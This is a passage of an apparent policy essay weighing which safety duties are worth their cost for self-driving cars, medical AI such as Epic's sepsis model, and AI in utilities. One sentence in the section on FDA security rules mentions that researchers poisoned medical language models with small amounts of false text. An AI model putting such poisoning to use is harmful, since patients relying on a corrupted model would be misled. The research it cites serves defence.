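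The agency's main source of information is a crash-reporting order from 2021. At first, companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. A change that took effect on 16 June 2025 set property-damage thresholds close to those for police reports, which removes many trivial cases. But it also ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes in which towing was the only sign of severity, so regulators now receive less information about the systems whose makers have the weaker incentives.

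Other changes make it easier to sell cars without human controls. NHTSA has proposed amending six standards that were written for vehicles with human drivers. One proposal would drop the requirement for a brake pedal in vehicles that people can never drive, while keeping the limits on stopping distance, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). Dropping the pedal is sensible, because a pedal that nobody can use costs money and prevents no harm. But a test of stopping distance shows only that the car stops when its software applies the brakes, not that the software will apply them when a child steps into the road.

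Tesla certified its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, without waiting for the amendments or applying for an exemption. In September 2026, the week Tesla opened the car to passengers in Austin, NHTSA began asking how the car could meet the existing standards. Tesla obtained an extension to 30 October, and IT之家 had found no further news by 3 December. Under self-certification, a company can expand a service while the regulator is still asking whether the vehicle is legal. Tesla had meanwhile expanded the service to Dallas and planned to open it in Miami on 10 December.

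The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in early 2026, would go further by requiring developers to prepare a safety case. It would also raise each manufacturer's annual sales cap for exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 and limit states' power to set their own performance rules. The limit on states matters because a state kept Waymo off the freeways until the company could prove its repair. A federal law that removed this power without giving NHTSA an equivalent one would leave the weakness in place.

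NHTSA publishes voluntary cybersecurity guidance and can treat a security flaw as a defect. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers publicly showed that they could take control of a moving Jeep over the internet. Federal standards had not required the company to look for the flaw beforehand.

### Approval before sale in other countries

Many other countries, including Japan and the members of the European Union, require an authority to approve each type of vehicle. They base much of the approval process on United Nations regulations, which the US does not apply. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have an audited system for managing cyber risks and to show that it has dealt with them in each vehicle type. Regulation 156 does the same for software updates, so that the authority can tell which version a car is running and whether a change affects its approval.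 Both have applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024.

Regulation 156 only partly addresses the kind of fault that sent Waymo's cars past school buses. An auditor can check that a company tests its updates and can trace them, but the audit would not necessarily have covered the case of a car waiting behind a school bus when the software calculated that the car was blocking the bus.

The UN's existing regulation on automated driving covers only automated lane keeping, mainly on motorways. In January 2026 a working group approved a much broader draft regulation, which would require a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring after sale. The UN's vehicle-rules forum was scheduled to vote on it in June 2026. Each country still decides whether its traffic law allows driverless cars.

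Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised car drives itself. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for that driving, and withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. Under an earlier law, the insurer compensates victims of a self-driving car first and can then claim against the manufacturer, so victims do not have to prove what went wrong in the software. The government plans to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

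The British standard is stricter than the comparisons that favour Waymo, because authorised cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a group that excludes the drunk and distracted drivers counted in the US averages. Compliance will also be harder to measure, because police records do not show how careful drivers usually are. The Act does not solve the problem of driver assistance, since the driver remains responsible while using it.

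China has written more of its rules as mandatory technical standards, which place the duty on the manufacturer. Since January 2026, new types of vehicle have had to meet standards for cybersecurity and software updates, and those with automated driving must carry a data recorder. In September 2025 the government published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, which would start in 2027. It includes tests of the system and of how it keeps the driver's attention.

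### The cost of waiting

The main objection to all these rules is that delay leads to more deaths. Its best-known source is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled two policies. The first allowed automated cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the second only once they were 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves varied how quickly the technology improved and people adopted it. The early policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly every case. Over 30 years, waiting never saved more lives, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

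Early release does better in their model because the cars start preventing deaths sooner and also improve sooner, as their makers learn from experience on the road. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety officials, makes a similar point in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. The association's chief executive objects that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

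The effect of delay depends on how safe the new cars are. Suppose a fleet would replace a billion miles of human driving a year. At the current US rate, human drivers would cause about ten deaths over that distance. If the fleet would cause 80% fewer deaths, each year of delay results in about eight additional deaths. If it would cause 10% fewer, a year's delay results in about one, and if it would cause 20% more, the delay prevents about two. As explained earlier, test-driving cannot distinguish the last two cases before release, so a regulator that insisted on proof might wait for decades.

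The calculation assumes that driverless miles replace human-driven ones. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. If a robotaxi drives two empty miles for every three with a passenger, the empty miles add risk that the passenger's own car would not have. A bad crash can also delay deployment. Uber and Cruise both closed their driverless programmes after crashes that destroyed public confidence.

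The objection is also much weaker against some duties than others. A duty to report miles, for example, does not keep cars off the road. California's ban keeps Waymo's cars only off freeways, where nobody has yet shown that they are safer than human drivers. If they are, the ban is causing avoidable deaths, and Waymo could help show that they are safer by publishing its freeway miles and crashes separately.

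Delaying a safety rule can also lead to deaths that the rule would have prevented. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a driver fails to react. The standard requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year at a cost of about $354 million, or roughly $1 million per life. US transport agencies value a saved life at more than $13 million, so by these estimates the rule's benefits far exceed its cost.

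On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposed delay to early tests in which 2025 models struggled to avoid collisions at high speed and in low light. Carmakers had already sued, arguing that current technology could not meet the standard. Phantom braking is another risk, and the agency is asking for evidence on how often it would happen.

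If the 2024 estimate is right, two years of the rule's full effect would save about 720 lives. The delay should lead to fewer deaths than that, because some models will meet the standard anyway. It could even save lives if carmakers would otherwise rush out systems that brake for shadows. The agency could avoid much of this trade-off by introducing the standard in stages. Almost all new cars already have some form of automatic braking, so carmakers could meet a lower speed requirement in 2029 and the full one in 2031. The EU has required automatic braking on all new cars since July 2024, with tests at much lower speeds.

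Automatic braking is also a good example of what a duty can add to a working market. Carmakers have supplied the feature, and buyers can see whether a car has it. But buyers can't tell how well it detects pedestrians at night, and those pedestrians have no say in the purchase.

### Duties that pass the test

Reporting miles driven is the easiest duty to justify for driverless fleets. Teoh and colleagues recommend monthly mileage figures for each location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised operation. Companies already know how far their cars drive, so reporting it costs little. Regulators could then calculate crash rates for every company instead of one, and insurers could charge dangerous fleets more. The figures should also separate freeways from other roads and each major software version from the next.

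Companies should also have to report serious violations that do not lead to a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus, entering a closed lane or blocking an emergency vehicle, because a crash-reporting order does not cover them. California has partly done this. Since July 2026, its police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the state.

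A duty to test particular behaviours before release also passes, provided the testing stays cheap. A tester can stage a school bus, a row of cones or an officer directing traffic hundreds of times in a few weeks. By the rule of three, a car that encounters 300 independent and varied lane closures and enters none of them probably fails in fewer than 1% of closures like those. The company could repeat the tests after any update that affects how its cars predict or respond to traffic. The tester should keep adding situations from recent incidents.

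A company whose repair has already failed once should have to satisfy an outside tester before it resumes the affected activity. This rule would have applied to Waymo's return to freeways in June. It puts no burden on a company whose first repair works, and it delays only the part of the service where the evidence is unfavorable. The regulator should have to decide within a fixed period, such as 30 days, so that a safe fleet does not sit idle because an agency is short of staff.

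Requiring proof of a lower death rate before release fails the test, because gathering that proof would take too many miles of driving and the requirement could cause more deaths than it prevented. Requiring pedals in a car designed to have no human driver also fails. Compulsory insurance adds little for a company as rich as Alphabet, but a start-up should have to carry enough to cover several severe crashes, which means far more than $5 million.

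The case for added duties is stronger for driver assistance, because the carmaker bears much less of the harm. Carmakers should have to block the system on unsuitable roads and fit cameras that check whether the driver is paying attention. They should also have to preserve crash data and give it to victims, which would make lawsuits more effective without any new standard for the software. NHTSA should again require reports of tow-away crashes, along with the miles driven with the system on. If those figures showed that drivers using a system crashed no more often than attentive drivers without it, there would be little reason to regulate it further.

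Security duties pass the test for both groups, mainly because one intrusion could affect thousands of cars at once. Even Alphabet or a large carmaker might be unable to pay for the damage from an attack on its whole fleet, and neither has years of claims data to estimate how likely such an attack is. Companies that sell cars in Europe already have to follow Regulation 155, so a similar American rule would cost them comparatively little. It would cost more for a company that operates only in the US, but that company has just as much reason to fear a flaw that affects every car it owns.

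## Applying the test to medicine

Harm from medical AI is harder to detect than harm from self-driving vehicles, so regulators know much less about how often it happens, and the makers of medical AI have less to fear from lawsuits. A collision between a robotaxi and a cyclist leaves a damaged car, a police report and usually a video. But if a program that reads scans misses a small tumour, the only trace is a report that looks normal, and the patient may not learn about the tumour for two years.

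The incentives depend on the kind of tool. A *scan reader* is software that marks possible tumours, and a company sells it to many hospitals. A hospital may build its own *prediction model* from its patients' records, for example to warn nurses that someone is getting worse. A *generative assistant* is a language model that suggests diagnoses to doctors or advises patients directly.

| Determinant | Scan reader | Hospital's own prediction model | Generative assistant |
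|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The maker knows the software; each hospital knows its own scanners and patients | The hospital can know both, if it measures results | The model's developer, the device maker and the hospital each know a part |
| Ability to pay | Ample for a large device company, doubtful for a start-up | Usually ample, through the hospital's malpractice insurance | Varies; a small company may build its product on a rich company's model |
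| Chance of suit | Low, because a doctor signed the report | Low, because patients rarely know that the model exists | Low, though a saved conversation can be good evidence |
| Administrative cost | Moderate, because a regulator already reviews these products | High, because thousands of hospitals could build models | High, because nobody has agreed on how to test them |

The hospital with its own model resembles Waymo, since it builds the system, runs it and deals with the people it may hurt. A fault in that model also affects only that hospital. The maker of a scan reader is more like the supplier of pump controllers, because one fault can affect hundreds of buyers who cannot see each other's results.

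### Why few patients sue

Patients who receive bad advice from medical AI are usually already ill. If one dies, the family will probably blame the disease. A family that does suspect a mistake will suspect the doctor first, because a doctor signed off on the diagnosis.

Most victims of ordinary medical negligence never make a claim either. For *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, Localio and colleagues (1991) examined about 30,000 hospital records from New York State. They identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, of whom only eight had filed a claim, or about 1.5% after weighting the sample to represent the state. The figure is old, but the use of software that few patients know about is unlikely to have increased the share who claim.

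Suppose that faults in a scan reader lead to 100 missed tumours a year, each doing $500,000 of harm, or $50 million in all. Better testing and monitoring would cost the maker $5 million a year and halve the misses, preventing $25 million of harm. If 2% of the patients recover damages, and the maker and the hospital each pay half, the maker bears 1% of the harm. Spending the $5 million would therefore save the maker only $250,000. The maker would have to bear a fifth of the harm before the spending paid for itself. A better contract with the hospital would not help much, because the two together bear only 2% of the harm.

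The doctor's signature is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

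A single hospital may not be able to tell that its software has got worse. Suppose software that reads scans normally misses 10% of tumours, and a new scanner raises that to 15%. A hospital with 40 tumour patients a year would expect six misses instead of four, but it would see six or more about one year in five even at the old rate. Fifty such hospitals that pooled their results would expect 300 misses instead of 200, a difference far too large to be chance.

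### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can kill within days, so hospitals want early warning of it. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, trained a model to score patients' risk of sepsis, using data from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. Random scores would do so 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76–83%, but the researchers found 63%.

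Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 843 of which involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. The study covered one hospital and did not measure whether the model harmed anyone.

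A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), suggested that the model's predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Its score was 87% when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay. The score fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* describes a sepsis model used by several health systems that relied on orders for intravenous antibiotics. Such a model is of little use, because a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

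In 2022 STAT, a health news site, reported that Epic was overhauling the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Concern for its reputation therefore did eventually push Epic to change the model, but only after outside researchers published results that its customers could not easily have produced themselves. Hospital staff notice useless alerts and complain about them, but they are less likely to blame the software for a patient it never flagged. A hospital also cannot easily replace its whole records system because one model in it is poor.

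An expert interviewed by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that hospitals must test models on their own patients, whatever the vendor reports. OR Manager (2025) describes an article by legal scholars who doubted that community hospitals have the resources for such tests. According to UC San Diego, with dozens of sepsis models on sale, health systems also cannot compare which facts about a patient each model uses.

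### Recalls and results in daily use

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), published in *JAMA Health Forum*, provides the broadest evidence on failures after sale. The researchers matched 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

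The recalls mostly involved devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on real patients or their data. This is a reason to ask for such tests, but the study cannot prove that their absence led to the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, possibly because their products have more users who could notice a fault. A recall can also be for a problem unrelated to the AI, such as a faulty cable or battery, and the figures leave out faults that nobody has noticed.

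Many devices that have never been recalled also lack validation. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised devices.

Reports of injuries are even harder to interpret. In February 2026 Reuters examined reports to the FDA about a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The agency had received eight reports of malfunction or injury in the roughly three years before the maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. The company that now owns the product denies that the AI caused any injuries. The reports are not enough to determine whether it did, because they do not establish what caused each event or how many operations took place.

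Sweden's MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, produced much better evidence. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, and most went to a single radiologist. The researchers then counted the cancers found between screenings, many of which the first reading could have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

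The 12% difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. But the trial is good evidence that AI saved a lot of work without making screening much less safe. The trial needed so many women and two years of follow-up because cancers between screenings are rare. A company selling to one hospital at a time will rarely collect evidence like this on its own.

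### Clearance, change plans and security

US law has three main routes to market for a medical device, which the trade magazine 24x7 lists as 510(k), de novo and premarket approval. Most AI devices use 510(k) *clearance*, in which the maker shows that its product is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. *De novo* review is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. *Premarket approval* is the strictest route and requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

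Clearance is quick because the FDA compares the product with an earlier one instead of evaluating it from scratch. The comparison is less useful for a trained model. Two models that read scans can have the same purpose and similar test scores but fail on different patients because they were trained on different scans. The earlier device may also have reached the market with little clinical evidence of its own.

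A maker can avoid a new review for every update by getting the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* in advance. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, how it will test each one, and the risks it expects. For example, a company might get permission to retrain its scan reader for new scanners as long as the new version still finds at least 90% of tumours in a fixed test. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

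These plans handle updates well because they let a maker repair a known fault quickly while remaining under some scrutiny. But a plan covers only changes the maker foresaw, and it does not address drift.

Section 524B of the federal device law deals with security. Since 2023, makers of new devices that can connect to the internet have had to do three things before they get to market:

1. Present a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them.
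2. Show that they have processes to keep the device secure, and provide repairs on a regular schedule, or as soon as possible for critical flaws.
3. Supply a list of the software components in the device, including free and commercial ones from other companies.

The component list is cheap to produce and very useful. When a flaw appears in widely used software, a hospital can check which of its machines contain that software. But the list doesn't cover training data, so a maker could comply fully without knowing who had access to the records that trained its model. That access matters because researchers have poisoned medical language models with tiny amounts of false text.

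Much medical software falls outside these rules because the law does not count it as a device. Since 2016, the law has exempted software that gives recommendations to health professionals, as long as they can review the reasons behind the recommendations and the software does not analyse images or signals. In 2022 the FDA interpreted this exemption narrowly, treating software that gave a specific risk score or a single recommendation as a device.

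In January 2026 the agency said it no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that reads medical scans still counts as a device. Software for urgent decisions generally does too, because the doctor has no time to check its reasoning.

The exemption makes sense when doctors can check the software's output. A doctor who sees that a patient's sepsis score rose because she has just ordered antibiotics will know that the alert adds no new information. But she cannot learn from a list of reasons how many patients the software failed to flag. The mammogram experiment also suggests that many doctors will accept a wrong answer they could have corrected.

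### When approval blocks a lawsuit

A 1976 federal law prevents states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from federal ones. The Supreme Court has decided that a jury's award can count as such a requirement. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. The Court held that the patient could not sue over the catheter's design or labelling because the FDA had given the device premarket approval.

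Makers of cleared devices get much less protection from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a woman sue over the failure of a cleared pacemaker, reasoning that the FDA had only compared it with an older product. At the time, the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 hours on a clearance.

Patients can sue over most AI devices because the FDA has cleared them but not approved them. Approved devices' protection from lawsuits is defensible if the agency has studied the product thoroughly and knows more about it than a jury would. It is harder to defend for a model that has become less accurate since the review.

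The bar removes more of a maker's incentive to improve safety when more victims would have sued. The maker of the scan reader in the earlier example would save only $250,000 through fewer claims, so it would skip the $5 million of testing with or without the bar. Suppose instead that a surgical robot's visible mistakes do $50 million of harm a year, half of the victims would win damages from the maker, and the same $5 million of testing would halve the harm. The maker would save $12.5 million in damages, so it would do the testing. If premarket approval blocked every claim, the maker would save nothing by testing and would skip it.

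A patient may still be able to bring one kind of claim, where the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. If the FDA makes monitoring a condition of approval, a maker that neglects it risks penalties and may also lose its protection from some lawsuits.

### Who should answer for a generative assistant

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI. Companies have kept to tasks, such as administration, that don't trigger device rules. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," said Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises them.

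On 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal powers it would need. Covington's lawyers warn that a formal policy could take months or years.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes an approach in which the FDA would judge risk by what the software does and how serious a wrong output would be. The software's role could range from giving information, to recommending an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. An assistant that summarises a record for a doctor would sit near the bottom of the scale, and one that changes a patient's insulin dose by itself would sit near the top.

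The agency would then test the assistant somewhat as medical schools test doctors. The maker would first run it on standard sets of questions, called *benchmarks*, and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by running the assistant in the background on real cases without anyone acting on its answers.

The second step matters because benchmarks can be a poor guide to what happens when people use a model. *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical situations. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than those who used their usual sources. Users left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from several. The models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at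 asking questions, but a maker can find that out only by testing them with users.

The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The trade depends on how much monitoring can detect. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a year, and doctors review a random 3,000 without finding a dangerous one. By the rule of three, up to about 1,000 dangerous answers a year could still get through. That might be acceptable if a doctor sees every answer before anyone acts on it, but not if the assistant prescribes drugs.

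Many assistants will run on a model from another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and that company may change the model at any time. Covington reports that the FDA would hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product. Model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, and device makers could refer to it. This would help the agency review a device before sale, but the device maker also needs either a contract that requires notice of model changes or the right to keep using the old version.

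The paper attracted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want makers held responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate them. But the American Medical Association has since assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools, in an issue brief covered by Healthcare Dive's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026).

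Both groups have an interest in the answer, since doctors would like to pay less for errors. But the economics supports dividing responsibility between doctors and makers. De Chiara and colleagues found that making the user liable works only if it leads the user to check. A doctor can check a suggested dose in a minute, so it is reasonable to hold her responsible for accepting a wrong one. She cannot check a summary of a 400-page record without reading all 400 pages, which would defeat the purpose of the summary, so the maker should be responsible for what it leaves out.

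The hospital controls some risks that neither of them can, because it decides which patients and tasks the assistant handles and knows when a new record system has changed the data. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but do not always do so, and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

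The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part risk scale but objects that the line between informing and directing is too unclear to place products on it reliably. It warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around the categories instead of the risks. It also points out that an assistant can mistakenly send healthy people to hospital or tell sick people to stay at home. Companies that want to avoid blame may prefer the first mistake, so a regulator should measure both.

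### Europe and Britain

European Union law requires an independent assessor, called a *notified body*, to examine most software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. For much decision-support software, this is stricter than American law. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a patient injured by a defective AI device can claim compensation from the manufacturer even if a notified body certified the device, whereas premarket approval in the United States can block such claims.

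The AI Act's requirements, including Article 15, will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028. In December 2025, as part of a wider reform of device law, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the AI Act, so that most of the Act's requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could later add equivalent requirements to device law.

One set of rules would reduce paperwork. But general device law contains little about training data, so the change would leave a gap unless the new requirements took effect at the same time. Suppliers would also have little reason to prepare for duties that the Commission had not yet written.

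Britain still relies on regulations from 2002, which let the makers of some medical software certify it themselves. Its regulator, the MHRA, began reform with monitoring rules, which since June 2025 have required manufacturers to collect more information about their devices in use and report serious incidents sooner. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test new products under its supervision. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend rules for AI in health care.

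The British government plans to put more software into higher risk classes and to accept some devices based on foreign approvals. This second change would save time, but it would also expose Britain to the weaknesses of American clearance. The National Health Service could help make up for them because it treats most patients and keeps national cancer records. It could compare the results of software that reads scans with later diagnoses much more cheaply than hundreds of separate American hospitals could.

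### What patients lose when review is too strict

Several AI tools seem to help patients a good deal, and keeping these tools out of hospitals means more patients die. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a different sepsis system at five American hospitals. Patients were about 19% less likely to die when staff confirmed the system's alert within three hours. Staff were not assigned at random to respond quickly, so part of the difference may have other causes. A study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic operator Penda Health covered almost 40,000 visits and found that doctors with a generative assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it.

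Rules can also make tools worse. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* argues that developers remove urgent alerts and specific probabilities from decision-support software so that the FDA will not treat it as a device. A doctor then sees that a patient is at "higher risk" rather than at 40% risk. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, made a related argument in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025). The January 2026 changes address part of this criticism.

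Review can also protect large companies from new rivals. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's growing demands throughout a product's life raise barriers to entry and lead hospitals to prefer vendors that already have regulatory experience.

Whether a review is worth the delay depends heavily on how long it takes. Suppose a company offers a new sepsis tool that has an 80% chance of being good and saving 200 lives a year, and a 20% chance of being bad and leading to 600 deaths before hospitals stop using it. A six-month review would lose an expected 80 lives through delay. A perfect review would prevent an expected 120 deaths, so this one is worthwhile only if it catches more than two-thirds of bad tools. If reviewers instead tested the tool on stored records within a month, the delay would lose about 13 lives, and the review would be worthwhile if it caught more than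 11% of bad tools. The Michigan researchers tested Epic's model on stored records, and a regulator could ask for the same.

More than 1,500 authorisations suggest that the need for clearance has not stopped companies from selling AI that reads scans. The argument about lost benefits is stronger for generative assistants, where nobody yet knows what evidence the FDA will want, and for models that hospitals build themselves.

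Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate set of rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

The four determinants mostly weigh against requiring commercial-style review for an academic hospital's models. The hospital knows its own patients, can usually pay for harm, and employs people who can test a model. If review cost $500,000 per model, a hospital with 30 models would have to spend $15 million and would probably abandon most of them. But its patients are no more likely to sue than other patients, so it still has too little reason to look for missed cases. It should have to register each model, test it on its own patients,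 check the results regularly and publish them.

The lighter rules should end when a model leaves the hospital that built it. A model that works in a large teaching hospital may fail in a rural one with older scanners and fewer specialists, and the rural hospital may be unable to detect the failure. EU law similarly lets hospitals make devices for their own patients under lighter rules if they don't transfer the devices to other organizations and no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs.

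### Which duties are worth their cost in medicine

Before selling a scan reader or prediction model, the maker should test it on patients from hospitals that did not supply the training data. The recall study gives some support for this duty, and the Epic case gives more. A test on stored records takes weeks and costs little compared with the harm from a tool that misses two-thirds of its cases. The maker of an assistant that recommends actions to patients should also test it with ordinary users, because scores on medical questions can greatly overstate how well it helps them.

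Makers should also have to tell hospitals what information a model uses, which patients' data it was trained on and how well it performed at each test site, all of which they already know. Since January 2025 a federal rule has required similar facts about prediction models in certified health record systems, but the US health department proposed dropping the requirement in December 2025. Keeping it would be one of the cheapest ways to help buyers choose better products.

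Monitoring after sale is harder to organise, and the industry opposes a general requirement. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, told the FDA that existing quality rules are enough and that duplicate ones could undermine safety and innovation, Healthcare Dive reported. The Paragon Health Institute also prefers to focus monitoring where it matters most. Their position is reasonable for low-risk software. A tool that sharpens images for a radiologist does not need as much attention as one that filters out scans so that no radiologist sees them.

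For high-risk tools the duty passes the test, because patients rarely sue and a single hospital has too few cases to notice a tool getting worse. The best arrangement is for hospitals to send patients' later diagnoses to a shared register and for makers to pay for the analysis. Suppose 500 hospitals use a scan reader and the register costs $2,000 a year per hospital, or $1 million in total. If each missed tumour causes $500,000 of harm, preventing two misses a year would cover the cost. The register would also relieve small hospitals of tests they cannot afford.

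Section 524B passes the test for the same reason as security duties for vehicles, since one flaw can affect every hospital that bought the device. The FDA should extend it to training data by asking device makers to record where their data came from and who could change it, and to keep those records for years.

Requiring a full new review after every update fails the test because change plans serve the same purpose at lower cost. Treating every hospital model as a commercial product also fails. Compulsory insurance makes sense for start-ups that could not pay for the harm caused by a fault across hundreds of hospitals, but it would do little to make them more careful while so few patients make claims.

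## Applying the test to power, water and other infrastructure

A failed substation can cut power to a hospital, a city's traffic lights and its water pumps, harming many more people than a missed tumour, which harms one patient. Most of the people affected will never recover their losses from the utility, let alone from the utility's software supplier.

### Where utilities use AI

Engineers sort a plant's computers into levels, from the controllers beside the machinery up to the office network. CISA and its partners use these levels to describe where AI is already used or could be.

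| Level | Typical use of AI | What a wrong output can do |
|---|---|---|
| Local controllers | Spotting anomalies, balancing loads, holding a safe state | Move equipment before anyone notices |
| Supervisory systems | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting staff | Raise a false alarm or miss a real fault |
| Site-wide systems | Forecasting maintenance and recommending actions | Lead staff to replace a good part or keep a bad one |
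| Business networks | Planning work, detecting intruders, answering questions | Waste money, or give an intruder a route into the plant |

OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* adds real-time load management and, more recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. A utility may also acquire AI without planning to, because some suppliers now build it into their devices. CISA warns that these devices may need an internet connection to work.

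The most important distinction is between AI that advises an operator and AI that controls equipment directly. A model that forecasts pump failures can be wrong for a week without harming anyone, as long as staff still inspect the pumps, but one that opens valves may do damage within seconds.

But software that only advises staff can also be dangerous when they depend on it. In August 2003 a software fault silently disabled the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. The alarm software was not AI and did not control any equipment, but without the alarms the operators did not realise that power lines were failing. The blackout that followed reached about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

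Too many alarms can have a similar effect. Suppose a utility has 100 pumps, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing a fault on any day. A model catches 95% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy pumps each day. Over 1,000 days it will raise about 95 true alarms and 999 false ones. Staff who find nothing wrong for about eleven in every twelve alarms may stop checking them. For this reason CISA tells operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults, and to check a model's advice against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the sound of the machine.

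### Why so little of the harm reaches the supplier

Shavell's four determinants mostly favour added duties for infrastructure. A utility knows its own pumps better than any regulator could, and the supplier knows its own AI model. But neither can easily find out how many other utilities depend on the same model or cloud company, whereas a regulator could by collecting this information from every operator.

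The cost of the harm can also exceed what even a large company could pay. Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the biggest American utilities, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 because of wildfire claims that it said could exceed $30 billion. Many water systems belong to small towns with little spare money.

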